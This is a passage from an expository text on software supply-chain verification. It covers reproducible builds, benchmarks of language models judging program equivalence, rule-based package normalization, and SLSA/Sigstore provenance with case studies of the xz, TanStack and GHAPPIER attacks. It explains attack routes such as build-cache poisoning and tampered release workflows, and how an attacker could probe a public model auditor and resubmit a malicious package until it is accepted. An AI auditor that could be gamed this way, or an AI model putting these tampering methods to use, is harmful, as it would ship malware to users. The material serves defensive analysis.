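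Most files in that group are harmless, at least in Java. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (Dietrich, 2026) examined 28 widely used Java packages whose published source differed from the source that Google or Oracle had used in a rebuild. In 23 of them, at least one source file was missing from the repository, nearly always because a tool had generated it during the build. In three others, the two builds had used different commits. One of these three was a database driver whose release tag pointed to an earlier commit than the code its developers had published. The study selected these packages because their sources differed, so they are not typical.

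### What a language model can do with the differences

An auditor model can do much of the tedious reading. Given an archive and a repository, it can list the files that differ, separate version stamps and copied libraries from the rest, guess which tool generated each remaining file, and flag any it can't account for. It can also follow clues that a tool with fixed rules misses, such as a changelog note that the project has moved.

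Some evidence suggests that models can recognize an attack in a list of changes. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) compiled liblzma from xz 5.4.7 and from the compromised 5.6.0, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini summarize the changed functions and judge whether the change was malicious. GPT-5 judged it malicious both from its own summaries and from GPT-5 mini's, but GPT-5 mini judged it benign from its own. Both models are now more than a year old. The case was also easy in one sense, because the xz attack was already famous and the models may have read about it in training.

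Suppose the photo viewer's archive contains a 20,000-line script that the repository lacks, and the model describes it as a standard configuration script from Autoconf, a common build tool. This may be true of 19,999 lines, but the text alone can't show that Autoconf generated the whole script. An attacker can run the real tool and then add a line. The altered script will have the same layout, comments and variable names as a real one, so the model's explanation will seem plausible in either case. The xz script was a genuine shared file with an addition of this kind.

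Many generators write "generated by" and their name at the top of a file, but anyone can type the same words, so the label doesn't prove where the file came from.

Testing the explanation requires running the generator on its input and checking that the output equals the file in the archive. The model can identify the tool, its version and the command, and a fixed program can then run the command and compare hashes. If the hashes match, the reviewer no longer needs the model's opinion about the file but still has to trust the generator, which could itself be compromised.

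If they don't match, the cause may still be harmless. When Dietrich built the Java package ST4 ten times, a tool called ANTLR generated the package's parser with its parts in different orders across builds. A model could explain that difference as well, but its explanation would again need a test, such as fixing the order in the generator and rerunning it.

### An executable with no source

All these methods assume that a source exists. But a language model can now edit a compiled program directly, and the edited version may never have had a source. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested six models on 100 small programs for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM processor design. Each program was about 1,500 bytes long and appeared in the prompt as ones and zeros, with a request such as raising a threshold from 56 to 84 or guarding against division by zero. The model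 had one attempt and no tools. It replied with a list of bits to find and replace, and hidden tests then ran the edited file.

Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 491 of 500 runs without a disassembler's listing of the instructions. Some of those prompts included source code, but the model still solved 94 of 100 without any source information. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 48% to 98% when the prompt included the listing, and the other four models solved at most 38% even with it. The programs were tiny, and most of the tasks that added new logic relied on unused space the compiler had left after each function, so the results may not carry over to a program the size of a web server.

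After a direct edit to a binary, the old source no longer describes the program. Somebody could write new source with the same behaviour, but compiling it would often give different bytes. Working from the bits alone, Claude Opus 5.5 solved tasks that called for new instructions in 416 runs. In 207 of those runs, it changed fewer bytes than recompiling the modified source would have. One edit in the study removed an instruction that the compiler always included there and used the space for a jump to code elsewhere in the program. The original compiler, with the original settings, would be unlikely to produce that file from any source. If an edit happens to give exactly the bytes the compiler would have produced, source written afterwards will match the binary, even though the binary was not compiled from it.

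The publisher of an edited file could still make a checkable claim by publishing the hash of the original file and the list of edits. A fixed program can apply the edits and compare the result with the download. But reviewers would have only a list of changed bits to read, and the study's five to eight tests per program could not rule out changes in behaviour that they did not cover.

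## Judging equivalence when the bytes differ

Suppose a rebuilder finds the right commit for the photo viewer, compiles it and gets a file whose hash differs from the download's. An intruder may have altered the published file, or the rebuilder's packaging tool may be one version newer than the publisher's. The hashes would differ in either case, so someone has to compare the contents of the two files.

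Diffoscope, the comparison tool that Debian's rebuilders use, helps by listing the differences between two files. Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025), in *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, ran it on 12,283 pairs of Java artifacts that had failed to reproduce. The median report was 102 kilobytes long, and the largest was 3.40 gigabytes. Even with a short report, the reader still has to work out whether any of the differences changes what the program does.

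### Same behaviour, different bytes

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same output for every possible input. The number of differing bytes is a poor guide to equivalence. Changing one byte of a program can make every output wrong. Compiling adder2 with and without optimization gives two files that behave identically but have little in common.

No program can decide behavioural equivalence for every pair of programs. If one could, it could also determine whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. For any program Q, one could write a program A that prints "done" and a program B that runs Q, discards its output and then prints "done". A and B behave alike exactly when Q stops, so deciding whether they are equivalent would also decide whether Q stops. A checker can still settle many pairs, but on others it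 must return no answer, run forever or risk being wrong.

The usual solution is a stricter rule, called a binary equivalence, that accepts two files only if every difference between them is of a kind reviewers already consider harmless. It will reject some pairs that behave identically, which takes up reviewers' time but doesn't let an attack through.

Dietrich and White set four requirements for such a rule. Identical files must always pass, and files that pass must behave the same. The rule must also be a mathematical equivalence relation, so that if X matches Y and Y matches Z, X matches Z. Finally, the tool that applies the rule must record the reason for each decision.

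One way to construct a binary equivalence is normalization, which Sharma and colleagues call canonicalization. A program converts each package p into a standard form, norm(p), that leaves out the harmless variation. Two packages are then equivalent if their standard forms are identical:

p₁ ≃ p₂ ⇔ norm(p₁) = norm(p₂)

This definition satisfies the mathematical requirement because equality already has those properties. Whether equivalent packages behave alike depends on what norm leaves out.

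### How daleq4py compares two packages

Dietrich and White built a normalizer for Python packages called daleq4py. It adapts an earlier tool, daleq, which compares Java bytecode, the instructions that a Java compiler produces. Daleq4py works in four steps:

1. It extracts a list of facts from each package. A fact gives a file, a property of that file and the property's value, and has its own identifier.
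2. It applies rules written in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. By default a fact passes through unchanged, but some rules remove or rewrite particular facts. The identifier of each derived fact records which rule produced it and from what.
3. It strips out the identifiers and working notes, leaving a plain text summary of each package.
4. It compares the two summaries and accepts the packages as equivalent only if the summaries are identical.

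The WHEEL file in absl-py 2.2.1, a library of common Python code, records that setuptools 75.6.0 built the package. If a rebuilder uses setuptools 76.0.0 and everything else is the same, the packages differ in two places, the WHEEL file and the RECORD file, because RECORD contains a hash of WHEEL.

| Fact | Published package | Rebuilt package | Effect of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build tool named in WHEEL | setuptools (75.6.0) | setuptools (76.0.0) | Removed, because setuptools is on a list of trusted build tools |
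| Hash of WHEEL listed in RECORD | begins PZU | a different hash | Removed, because daleq4py examines the files directly |
| Hash of app.py | begins d16269 | begins d16269 | Removed in favour of the next row |
| Hash of app.py after normalization | begins 5985fb | begins 5985fb | Kept |

The summaries now agree, and daleq4py accepts the pair. If an intruder had added an instruction to app.py, the last row would differ and the tool would reject the pair. To compute that row, daleq4py first removes comments from the file and standardizes its formatting, so a reworded comment or a Windows line ending doesn't change the row. Other rules account for dependency lists that differ only in their quotation marks and licence files that newer tools put in a different folder.

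This tolerance also lets rebuilders use different versions of the same tools, or even different packaging tools, and still confirm each other's results.

### How many differences the rules explain

The Python results come from the macaron and oss-rebuild packages described earlier. For Java, Sharma and colleagues tested normalization at two levels. JNorm rewrites the bytecode to remove variations that compilers introduce, and oss-rebuild's normalizer standardizes features of the surrounding archive, such as file order and timestamps. The researchers then wrote Chains-Rebuild, which adds rules for causes of differences they had found in their own data.

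| Method | Pairs compared | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| daleq4py, macaron's rebuilds | 5,960 with matching Python source | 3,588 (60.2%) |
| daleq4py, oss-rebuild's rebuilds | 5,541 with matching Python source | 4,374 (78.9%) |
| jNorm, Java | 898 non-identical artifacts with bytecode | 267 (29.7%) |
| oss-rebuild's normalizer, Java | 12,283 non-identical artifacts | 1,165 (9.5%) |
| Chains-Rebuild, Java | 12,283 non-identical artifacts | 3,303 (26.9%) |

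The Python and Java rates have different denominators. The Python rows include packages that were already identical byte for byte, while the Java rows exclude such artifacts, which makes the Java rates look worse. The Python percentages are also not directly comparable with the earlier rates of identical rebuilds, which were shares of all rebuilds, whether or not the source matched. Counting equivalent packages as well as identical ones raises macaron's total from 1,092 to 3,588 and oss-rebuild's from 1,131 to 4,374.

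Daleq4py still rejected 2,372 of macaron's packages and 1,167 of oss-rebuild's. Many of these may also have only harmless differences, because the rule set is incomplete. New rules could help a lot, since Chains-Rebuild accepted almost three times as many artifacts as the normalizer it extends. Normalization can also help verify old releases, since nobody can go back and fix their original builds.

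### How a bad rule could hide an attack

Every rule discards information, and a careless one can discard the attack. Suppose a normalizer ignored spaces at the start of a line, on the theory that spacing is only formatting. In Python, those spaces determine which instructions a condition controls:

```
# Published source
if password_ok:
    record_visit()
    open_door()

# Altered package
if password_ok:
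    record_visit()
open_door()
```

The altered package opens the door for everyone, but the normalizer would report that the two versions match. Daleq4py avoids this mistake by parsing each Python file into a tree, where open_door() is inside the condition in one version and outside it in the other. Sharma and colleagues warn more generally that incorrect canonicalization can remove meaningful differences and make an unreproducible build pass as reproducible.

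An attacker might also try to forge the facts. Daleq4py uses names that begin with @ for the properties it computes itself, such as the hashes of app.py. A malicious package could contain a metadata entry with one of these names and a false value, to try to make its summary match a clean package's. The tool therefore renames any such entry and issues a warning.

Nobody has used a machine to check that the rules preserve behaviour. Dietrich and White rely on careful human review, which is feasible because the rules are explicit and the tool records where it applied them. The records leave out some conditions, such as the requirement that a build tool's name be on the trusted list, so a reviewer sometimes has to read the rule as well.

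### Files that change after the build

Some published files contain bytes that outsiders can't reproduce. An Android app file, for example, includes its developer's signature, which a rebuilder can't create without the developer's private key. If T is the step that adds the signature, users receive T(B), but the rebuilder can produce only the unsigned build B.

F-Droid copies the published signature onto its own build and tests whether it verifies. This test is strict with Android's newer signature formats, because the signature covers every byte outside the block that holds it. In one F-Droid diffoscope report on the app Aurora Store, the copied signature failed because the hash it contained did not match the rebuilt app.

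A comparison program can instead skip the signature, but the skipped bytes may still matter if the app can read them. In a 2023 mailing-list discussion, a participant named Marc thought that an Android app might be able to read its own signing data while running. He asked how much of the signing block's space could be abused and whether it could hold an entire second app. An attacker would also need the app's ordinary code to read the hidden data, which would do nothing on its own. The xz attacker similarly split the attack between a script and two test files.

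The developers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, maintain a script that compares the Google Play version with one built from source, skipping files they expect to differ, such as signing information. By 2025, Google Play's processing had started adding attributes to some of the app's XML files. Reproducible Builds (2025) quotes the developer Greyson Parrelli as writing that "we can't just exclude a whole file from the comparison" in this case. Skipping the XML files would also hide any other changes to them.

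Parrelli saw no reasonable option except to examine the differences within those files, but had hesitated because this would complicate a very readable script. Readability matters for security here because users who can't follow the script's exceptions can't tell whether one of them would let a malicious change through.

### Can a language model judge what is left?

For each difference in the 1,167 oss-rebuild packages that daleq4py rejected, a language model could suggest a likely cause and classify the difference as harmful or harmless, far faster than an engineer could. The danger is that it will accept a harmful difference as harmless, since the opposite mistake only wastes a reviewer's time.

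*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The 400 pairs in x86-64 assembly, the readable form of the machine code used in most PCs, averaged only 14 lines per program. The researchers made these pairs with a superoptimizer, a program that searches for faster instruction sequences. They labeled a pair equivalent if the superoptimizer could prove the new sequence equivalent to the original, and inequivalent if the new sequence failed a test. In one equivalent pair, a compiler's version counts the 1s in a binary number with a loop, while the superoptimizer's version uses a single instruction.

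OpenAI's o3-mini did best on assembly, with 84.5% correct. It recognized 99.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 69.5% of the equivalent ones, so nearly all its errors were equivalent pairs it judged to be different. It was less cautious with two programs for graphics processors. It correctly judged them equivalent, but wrongly gave the same answer when the researchers removed an instruction that made parallel tasks wait for one another, and again when they removed a different one.

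Newer models can score highly on short programs. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) took introductory Python programs, made up to five small changes to each, and asked models whether the result was equivalent to the original. Qwen3-235B was right on 99.69% of 4,500 pairs. But a correct verdict didn't always mean that the model had found the important difference. Mistral-Small-24B reached 94.71% on the same question, but when asked which change had altered the program's behaviour, it was right only 54.44% of the time.

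Programs written by different people are harder to compare. Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026) used solutions to programming contests in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, accepted 5.5% of inequivalent pairs as equivalent on the easiest problems and 33.3% on the hardest. It was also more likely to make this mistake when the two programs were structured similarly. That is worrying for verifying binaries, because a tampered program would normally resemble the original closely.

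O4-mini also gave inconsistent answers across three runs in 162 of 900 cases. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash the 81 cases that o4-mini got wrong in at least two runs. Both newer models solved 19 of them, and all three models failed on 24. Some of the apparent failures were due to the benchmark, since the researchers found problems with its labels in 17 of the 81 cases.

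Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, tested five more recent models on 200 pairs of small programs in two invented languages. GPT-6.1-Sol gave the right verdict every time, but all the pairs were equivalent, so always answering "equivalent" would have scored just as well. Correct verdicts could also rest on false reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged two versions of a graphics loop to be equivalent, but it claimed that the variable x had the same value in both at the start of every pass. In one run, x was 0 in one version and 5 in the other.

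The same study contains a better measure of wrongful acceptance. Each model judged individual claims from its own proofs of equivalence, and the researchers checked the same claims with an automatic solver. The models agreed with the solver 98.82% of the time, but most of the claims were true. Of the 411 claims that the solver refuted, the models accepted 27, or 6.6%. Complete proofs in a stricter format are harder. In *OEIS-Equiv* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved none of 200 equivalences in the proof language Lean, although it had written one of the two programs in every pair.

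The newest evidence on real assembly comes from *sail-x86* (2026), which describes a precise mathematical model of the x86-64 instruction set. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra 5,446 short blocks of handwritten assembly from programs such as FFmpeg, OpenSSL and Linux, and asked for shorter versions that did the same thing. It proposed 789. An automatic check proved 714 equivalent and refuted 41. It could not settle 29 within the time limit, and the other 5 were not valid assembly. Each proposal was in effect a claim of equivalence, and at least 5% of those claims were false, although GPT-6 Astra was writing code rather than judging someone else's.

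Of the 41 refuted proposals, 39 deleted an instruction that changes the stack pointer, a register that keeps track of the program's working memory. Nothing later in the block used the register, but the code after the block did.

A refuted proposal from a related experiment is harder to spot. An FFmpeg routine multiplies two numbers from 0 to 255, divides the product by 255 and rounds down. With x as the product, the original code and the model's replacement were

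f(x) = (x + 1 + ((x + 1) >> 8)) >> 8

q(x) = ((x + 128) × 257) >> 16

where >> 8 means dividing by 256 and dropping the remainder, and >> 16 does the same with 65,536. The replacement is a common formula for dividing by 255, but it rounds to the nearest whole number. For the inputs 128 and 1, the original returns 0 and the replacement returns 1.

### A fixed rule or a learned judgement

The FFmpeg error was an accident, but an attacker would look for changes like it on purpose. Nobody in these experiments tried to disguise a harmful difference as a routine one, so the error rates are a poor guide to how a model would do against an attacker. If the model is publicly available, the attacker can also test versions of the malicious package on it in private and release one that it accepts.

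An attacker can also study public rules and may find a gap. But a reviewer can correct the line of code that contains the gap and rerun every past comparison, whereas a model that accepts something it shouldn't has no comparable line to fix.

Repeatability matters for a similar reason. Daleq4py always gives the same result for the same two packages and rules. If a model's answer varies, a dishonest publisher can resubmit a malicious package until the model accepts it. If the model wrongly accepts that package 5% of the time, the chance that it does so at least once in twenty independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

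Fixed rules can also be unsound, as the indentation example shows. But people can review a rule before anyone relies on it, and that review covers every package the rule applies to. A model, by contrast, makes a new judgement for each pair, and a reviewer who checks one judgement learns little about the next.

A model can still reduce the backlog without being allowed to accept packages. It might find that hundreds of rejected pairs differ in the same way and draft a rule for them, which a person could review and daleq4py could apply. It could also look for an input on which two versions behave differently. Anyone can run both versions of the FFmpeg routine on 128 and 1 and see that they disagree, however those inputs were found. Tests can establish equivalence only if they cover every possible input, which is practical for a routine with 65,536 pairs of inputs but not for a web server.

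## Signed provenance: SLSA, in-toto and Sigstore

A rebuild can take hours, and if the result differs from the download, someone still has to work out why. Publishers can offer evidence that takes less work to check. During the build, the service that builds a program can record where and how it was built and from what source, then sign the record. This record is called provenance. An attestation is any signed statement about an artifact, and signed provenance is the most common kind.

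Signed provenance relies mainly on three projects. In-toto defines a standard format for statements about software. Sigstore runs a free signing service and a public log. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what provenance should contain, how users should check it and how well the build service should resist tampering.

### From commit to installation

Suppose the photo viewer is a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. The company builds it with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build and test commands on GitHub's machines. The commands are in a workflow, which is a file in the repository. A release then goes through these steps:

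1. A developer tags a commit as v3.2.0, which starts the release workflow on a fresh virtual machine.
2. The workflow builds the package. The npm client computes the package's hash and writes an in-toto statement that pairs the hash with the repository, commit and workflow.
3. GitHub issues an identity token to the running job. This is a short signed message that identifies the repository, workflow and commit. The standard behind it is called OpenID Connect, or OIDC.
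4. The client creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
5. The client signs the statement with the private key, then discards the key.
6. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and returns a proof that it has done so.
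7. The client uploads the package and the attestation to npm.
8. A user downloads both, and a verification program checks one against the other.

With this design, maintainers don't have to guard a signing key for years, and there is no key for a later intruder to steal. But an intruder who gets into the workflow while it is running can request a certificate just as the client does.

Before accepting the upload, npm checks whether the uploader may publish the package. Maintainers used to prove this with a password or a long-lived access token, which a thief could reuse. With trusted publishing, they instead register a particular workflow with npm, and npm accepts uploads with an identity token from that workflow.

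### Checking the record

A shortened provenance record for the photo viewer might look like this. Real records have full web addresses where this one has short names.

```
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "photo-viewer 3.2.0",
    "digest": { "sha512": "9f2c..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "GitHub Actions workflow",
      "externalParameters": {
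        "workflow": {
          "repository": "viewer-co/photo-viewer",
          "ref": "refs/tags/v3.2.0",
          "path": "release.yml"
        }
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "41c7..." }
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "GitHub-hosted runner" }
    }
  }
}
```

The verifier first checks the signature on the whole record to detect any edits made after signing, then checks the individual fields. Most examples in the last column come from SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a catalogue of attacks and defences.

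| Field | Check | What a failure may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| subject, digest | Equals the hash of the downloaded file | Someone changed the file after the build |
| predicateType | Is the provenance format the verifier expects | The statement is about something else, such as a test result |
| builder | Is on the verifier's list of trusted builders, and matches the signer | Someone built the package on another machine |
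| repository | Is the project's official repository | The build used an unofficial copy of the code |
| ref, gitCommit | Belong to a release tag or branch | The build used an experimental branch |
| buildType, path and other parameters | Have expected values, with no unknown extras | Someone ran a debugging workflow or added a compiler setting |

The job can influence the statement, but Fulcio fills in the certificate from GitHub's token. A careful verifier therefore also checks that the repository and commit in the statement match those in the certificate.

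SLSA describes three ways for a verifier to get the expected values. The verifier can accept the first version it sees and raise an alarm when a later version's provenance differs. The producer can publish the expected values through a channel that an attacker can't easily alter. Or the package's name can contain the location of its source, as in Go. Accepting the first version is the easiest, but it offers no protection if that version is already malicious.

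A short program can do these checks, and they would have exposed some real attacks. SLSA's examples include The Great Suspender, a browser extension whose published version did not come from its purported source, and Codecov, a testing service whose attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file directly to the storage that users downloaded from. In both cases the provenance would have been missing or listed the wrong source, but someone would have had to check it to notice.

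### What the transparency log adds

The certificate expires after ten minutes, so a user who installs the photo viewer a year later needs evidence that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. The log provides that evidence by recording when it received the signature.

The log also has to make it hard for its operator to alter old entries. It does this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs together, until one value covers everything. With four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, and a hash function H,

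h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The operator signs the root. To prove that the log contains the third entry, the operator sends the user h₄ and h₁₂. The user hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂. If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs about thirty hashes. A similar proof shows that a new root still includes every entry under an old one.

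SLSA calls such logs "guaranteed to be immutable", which is a little too strong. An operator could show different people different versions of the log, and they would discover this only if they, or monitors acting for them, compared the roots they had received.

Rekor will record the attestation of a malicious package just as it would any other, so an entry in the log isn't an endorsement. But the entry is public evidence of the signature, so if someone obtains a certificate for the photo viewer's workflow and signs with it, the company can find the signature in the log and check which of its releases, if any, the signature belongs to.

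### The build levels

SLSA grades build services because a signature is worth little if anyone using the service can get it to sign a false record. Version 1.2 of the specification, which was SLSA's current version in June 2026, has separate tracks for builds and for source code. SLSA's *Build* defines these levels:

| Level | Requirement | Threat addressed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
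| L0 | None | None | Anything |
| L1 | Provenance exists | Mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong commit | Anyone can forge the record |
| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build | Malicious code running during the build can interfere with it |
| L3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from build commands | Tampering during the build | Someone who controls the service can still cheat |

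SLSA has each verifier keep a list of builders with the highest level it trusts each one to meet, instead of relying on the builder's own description. In SLSA's example, a builder claims L3 but a verifier trusts it only to L2. A builder that isn't on the list gets L1 at most.

The SolarWinds attackers swapped a source file while the build was running. An L2 build service that did not detect the swap would have signed a record naming the clean commit. L3 would have made such interference harder, and SLSA lists SolarWinds as an attack that its higher levels help to resist. But the attackers were on the build server, and under the specification, L3 does not cover a compromise of the build platform. Some designs try to reduce dependence on the platform by using special hardware to attest to the builder.

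### The source track

Even a perfectly isolated build service will compile malicious source code. SLSA dropped its requirements for source code in version 1.0, but version 1.2 covers the subject again in a separate track on how a project accepts changes. SLSA's *Source* describes the track's levels.

| Level | Requirement | Threat addressed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Keep the source in a version control system | Confusion about which revision a release used |
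| L2 | Preserve the history and issue signed records of each change | Rewritten history and false claims about who changed what |
| L3 | Enforce the project's own rules continuously, such as passing tests | Changes that bypass those rules |
| L4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch | A single dishonest or compromised insider |

The track also requires projects to prevent anyone from moving or deleting release tags, which would rule out the tag changes that Rapaport and colleagues counted in public repositories. It requires hosting services to record when a project switches off a rule. If an intruder with administrator rights disables reviews for an hour, the project can't claim an unbroken record of reviews for that hour.

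Ordinary Git history doesn't prove who wrote a commit, because the author field accepts any text. In the TanStack attack in May 2026, the attacker wrote a commit under the name "claude" with a plausible GitHub address. TanStack's *Postmortem* notes that the identity was fabricated and had nothing to do with Anthropic's model. L2 records rely on the account that logged in instead of the author field.

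All four levels are about how a change got into the repository. Two reviewers can approve a backdoor without recognizing it, especially if it is disguised as test data, as the one in xz was.

### What valid provenance establishes

If the signature and the hash are valid, the user knows that a named builder signed a statement about this hash. With npm's arrangement, "the builder signed" means that somebody or something obtained a certificate for the release workflow and used it. To infer source correspondence, the claim that P(S, E) = B, the user has to accept several more premises.

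Trusting signed provenance requires, among other things, that only the intended build could have used the builder's identity. If other code obtains the identity token, it can sign a statement about any file.

Another is that the build used the commit in the record. A workflow can start from one commit and then create or fetch another, as freezegun's release process did.

The build environment E, including any files left over from earlier builds, must also be clean. SLSA's format can list such inputs, but the specification doesn't require the list to be complete.

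The build commands must also produce the artifact from the source, but they may do something else. Suppose the photo viewer's workflow ignores the source and downloads a finished package from another server. Its provenance could still list the official repository, the right commit and the correct hash. SLSA allows a build to report any output hash, because any build could have produced a given file by copying it. If an attacker claims someone else's package as the output of their own repository, the verifier will reject that repository. But if the official repository's workflow copies the package, the only way to find out is to read the workflow.

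Finally, the user has to trust the services involved. GitHub could issue a false identity token, and Fulcio could issue a certificate to the wrong party.

Even if all these premises hold, the user still doesn't know whether the source code is malicious. Two attacks in 2026 show the difference between valid provenance and trustworthy source code.

### TanStack: a genuine workflow with an intruder inside

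TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in about six minutes. The malware stole passwords and cloud credentials from the machines that installed it, then tried to republish itself through other packages the victims maintained. According to SLSA's account, the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath.

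The attacker never stole an npm password or token. They proposed a change to TanStack's code from their own copy of the repository, and an automatic test ran the proposed code before anyone reviewed it. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded libraries that TanStack's workflows shared to save time. The attacker then removed all the changes from the proposal and closed it.

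Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged two unrelated fixes. Each merge started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files from the cache. The attacker's code then ran inside the genuine workflow, took the workflow's identity token and uploaded the packages directly. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the malware had broken the tests that came before it.

The resulting provenance was valid, and SLSA reports that the builder, repository and workflow in it were correct. A verifier that compared those fields with the expected values would have accepted the packages.

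A rebuild would very probably have exposed the malicious packages. TanStack doesn't report doing one, and its postmortem doesn't say which commit the attestations contained. But SLSA says they pointed to the main branch, and the postmortem traces the malicious code to the cache, not to anything the maintainers had merged. The published packages contained an extra file of about 2.3 megabytes and an extra dependency entry. An outsider who rebuilt from the main branch with freshly downloaded libraries would have had no reason to get either. Even if TanStack's packages aren't normally identical from one build to the next, a comparison tool would have listed a large file that nothing in the repository could explain.

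In the earlier notation, S was clean, E was not, and the record described E too loosely for anyone to notice.

The extra dependency also had a misleading address, which combined TanStack's official repository with the hash of a commit that had never been part of TanStack's code. GitHub lets users reach a commit in someone's copy of a repository through the original's address. A commit hash fixes the exact files, but it doesn't show that the project accepted them. SLSA recommends checking that a commit is reachable from an expected branch, and this one would have failed that check.

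### Would a higher level have stopped it?

Several reports described the TanStack packages as having valid SLSA Build L3 attestations. The SLSA project disputes this, saying that npm's built-in provenance meets L2, which requires a hosted service and a signature but not isolation. At L3, a build must not be able to plant false entries in another build's cache, and build commands must not be able to reach the signing secrets. The attacker did both, so a platform that met L3 would have blocked this route.

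That is true almost by definition, and users still have to find out which platforms meet L3. The mistaken reports suggest this isn't easy. On GitHub, a project can reach L3 by running its build in a shared workflow that someone else maintains. SLSA acknowledges that trust then moves to whoever controls that workflow.

SLSA also notes that checking attestations against a stricter policy won't help once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, because the evidence can be accurate even though the build was not what the producer intended. It recommends that independent parties also rebuild the software, since they don't share the original build's cache.

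It also suggests watching for packages that appear during failed workflow runs. Both TanStack runs failed, so such an alert would have gone off within minutes, but only because the attacker was careless. TanStack says it was lucky that the tests broke, and that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. TanStack did not monitor its own releases, and outside researchers raised the alarm within about twenty minutes.

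After the attack, TanStack cleared its caches, removed unsafe patterns from its workflows and pinned its third-party build tools to exact commit hashes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

### GHAPPIER: an honest record of dishonest source

*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes an investigation of a simpler attack by the security firm CloudSEK. On 9 September 2026, an attacker used the account of the maintainer of a small npm package, @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, for 105 minutes. CloudSEK couldn't establish how the attacker got in, but suspects malware on a developer's machine.

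The attacker used the account, which could change the main branch, to edit the release workflow so that any change to that branch would start a release. Fourteen minutes later, they edited the workflow again so that it could publish without anyone's approval. The first malicious release failed and broke installation of the package. The next release, version 0.2.21, contained GHAPPIER, a small program that fetches further malware and eventually gives the attacker remote control of the machine. That release was the latest version for a little over 35 minutes.

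GitHub ran the build, npm accepted the upload, and the attestation, which records the attacker's own commit, is still in Sigstore's public log. CloudSEK found no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in GitHub, npm or any package. It wrote that provenance "attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

A rebuild from that commit should produce the same malicious package, because the attacker had put the malicious code in the source. Even independent rebuilders would therefore have found no mismatch. SLSA's build track would not have helped either, since even an L3 service would have compiled the commit correctly.

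A second reviewer, which SLSA requires at Source L4, might have stopped this attack, because one stolen account would not have been enough to change the main branch. CloudSEK also recommends an alert for changes to the conditions that start a release workflow. Here it would have given 14 minutes' warning before the workflow could publish. Neither defence would have stopped the TanStack attacker, who did not get any code merged or change the release workflow.

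The malicious code was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file. Investigators at least knew from the provenance which commit to read and, unlike in the TanStack case, people reading the source had a chance of finding the malicious code.

In June, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious commits outside the normal branches of several repositories, which avoided code review. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 affected npm packages, with about 80,000 weekly downloads in total. All the malicious releases it describes had valid SLSA provenance. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in August attackers published ten malicious versions of a code generator, also with valid provenance. Anyone who accepted packages because they had a valid attestation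 would have accepted all of these releases.

A policy that also required source attestations could have caught the Red Hat releases, because a commit outside the protected branches has no record of review.

### Changes at npm

GitHub, which owns npm, announced in June 2026 that version 12 of the npm client would be available from July. *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) lists three things that version 12 blocks unless the user allows them: scripts that run automatically during installation, dependencies fetched directly from Git repositories, and packages from addresses outside the registry.

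The TanStack malware relied on a Git dependency with an installation script, so the new defaults would have blocked that script. They would not have stopped GHAPPIER, which ran when the user started the program. Paul McCarty, a security researcher whom Poireault quotes, doubts that the defaults will work in practice, because developers who need a build to finish will approve the blocked scripts without reading them. The defaults also restrict only what a package can do during installation and do not check whether it matches its claimed source.

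Another change fixed a flaw in trusted publishing itself. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm identified a trusted repository by its name rather than by its permanent GitHub ID number. If the photo viewer's company renamed its GitHub account and a stranger registered the old name, a check based on the name might accept the stranger's repository as the company's. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

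Bloom counted more than 1,500 packages exposed to this flaw, with over 10 million downloads in total. The count does not show how many packages use trusted publishing or have been attacked. The same weakness can affect anyone who verifies provenance against a repository's name, because the name may later refer to a different repository. Few people checking by hand would notice. Bloom, which sells security software, estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, and says it stopped one customer's agent from installing a package with this flaw.

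## Proof that the compilation was carried out correctly

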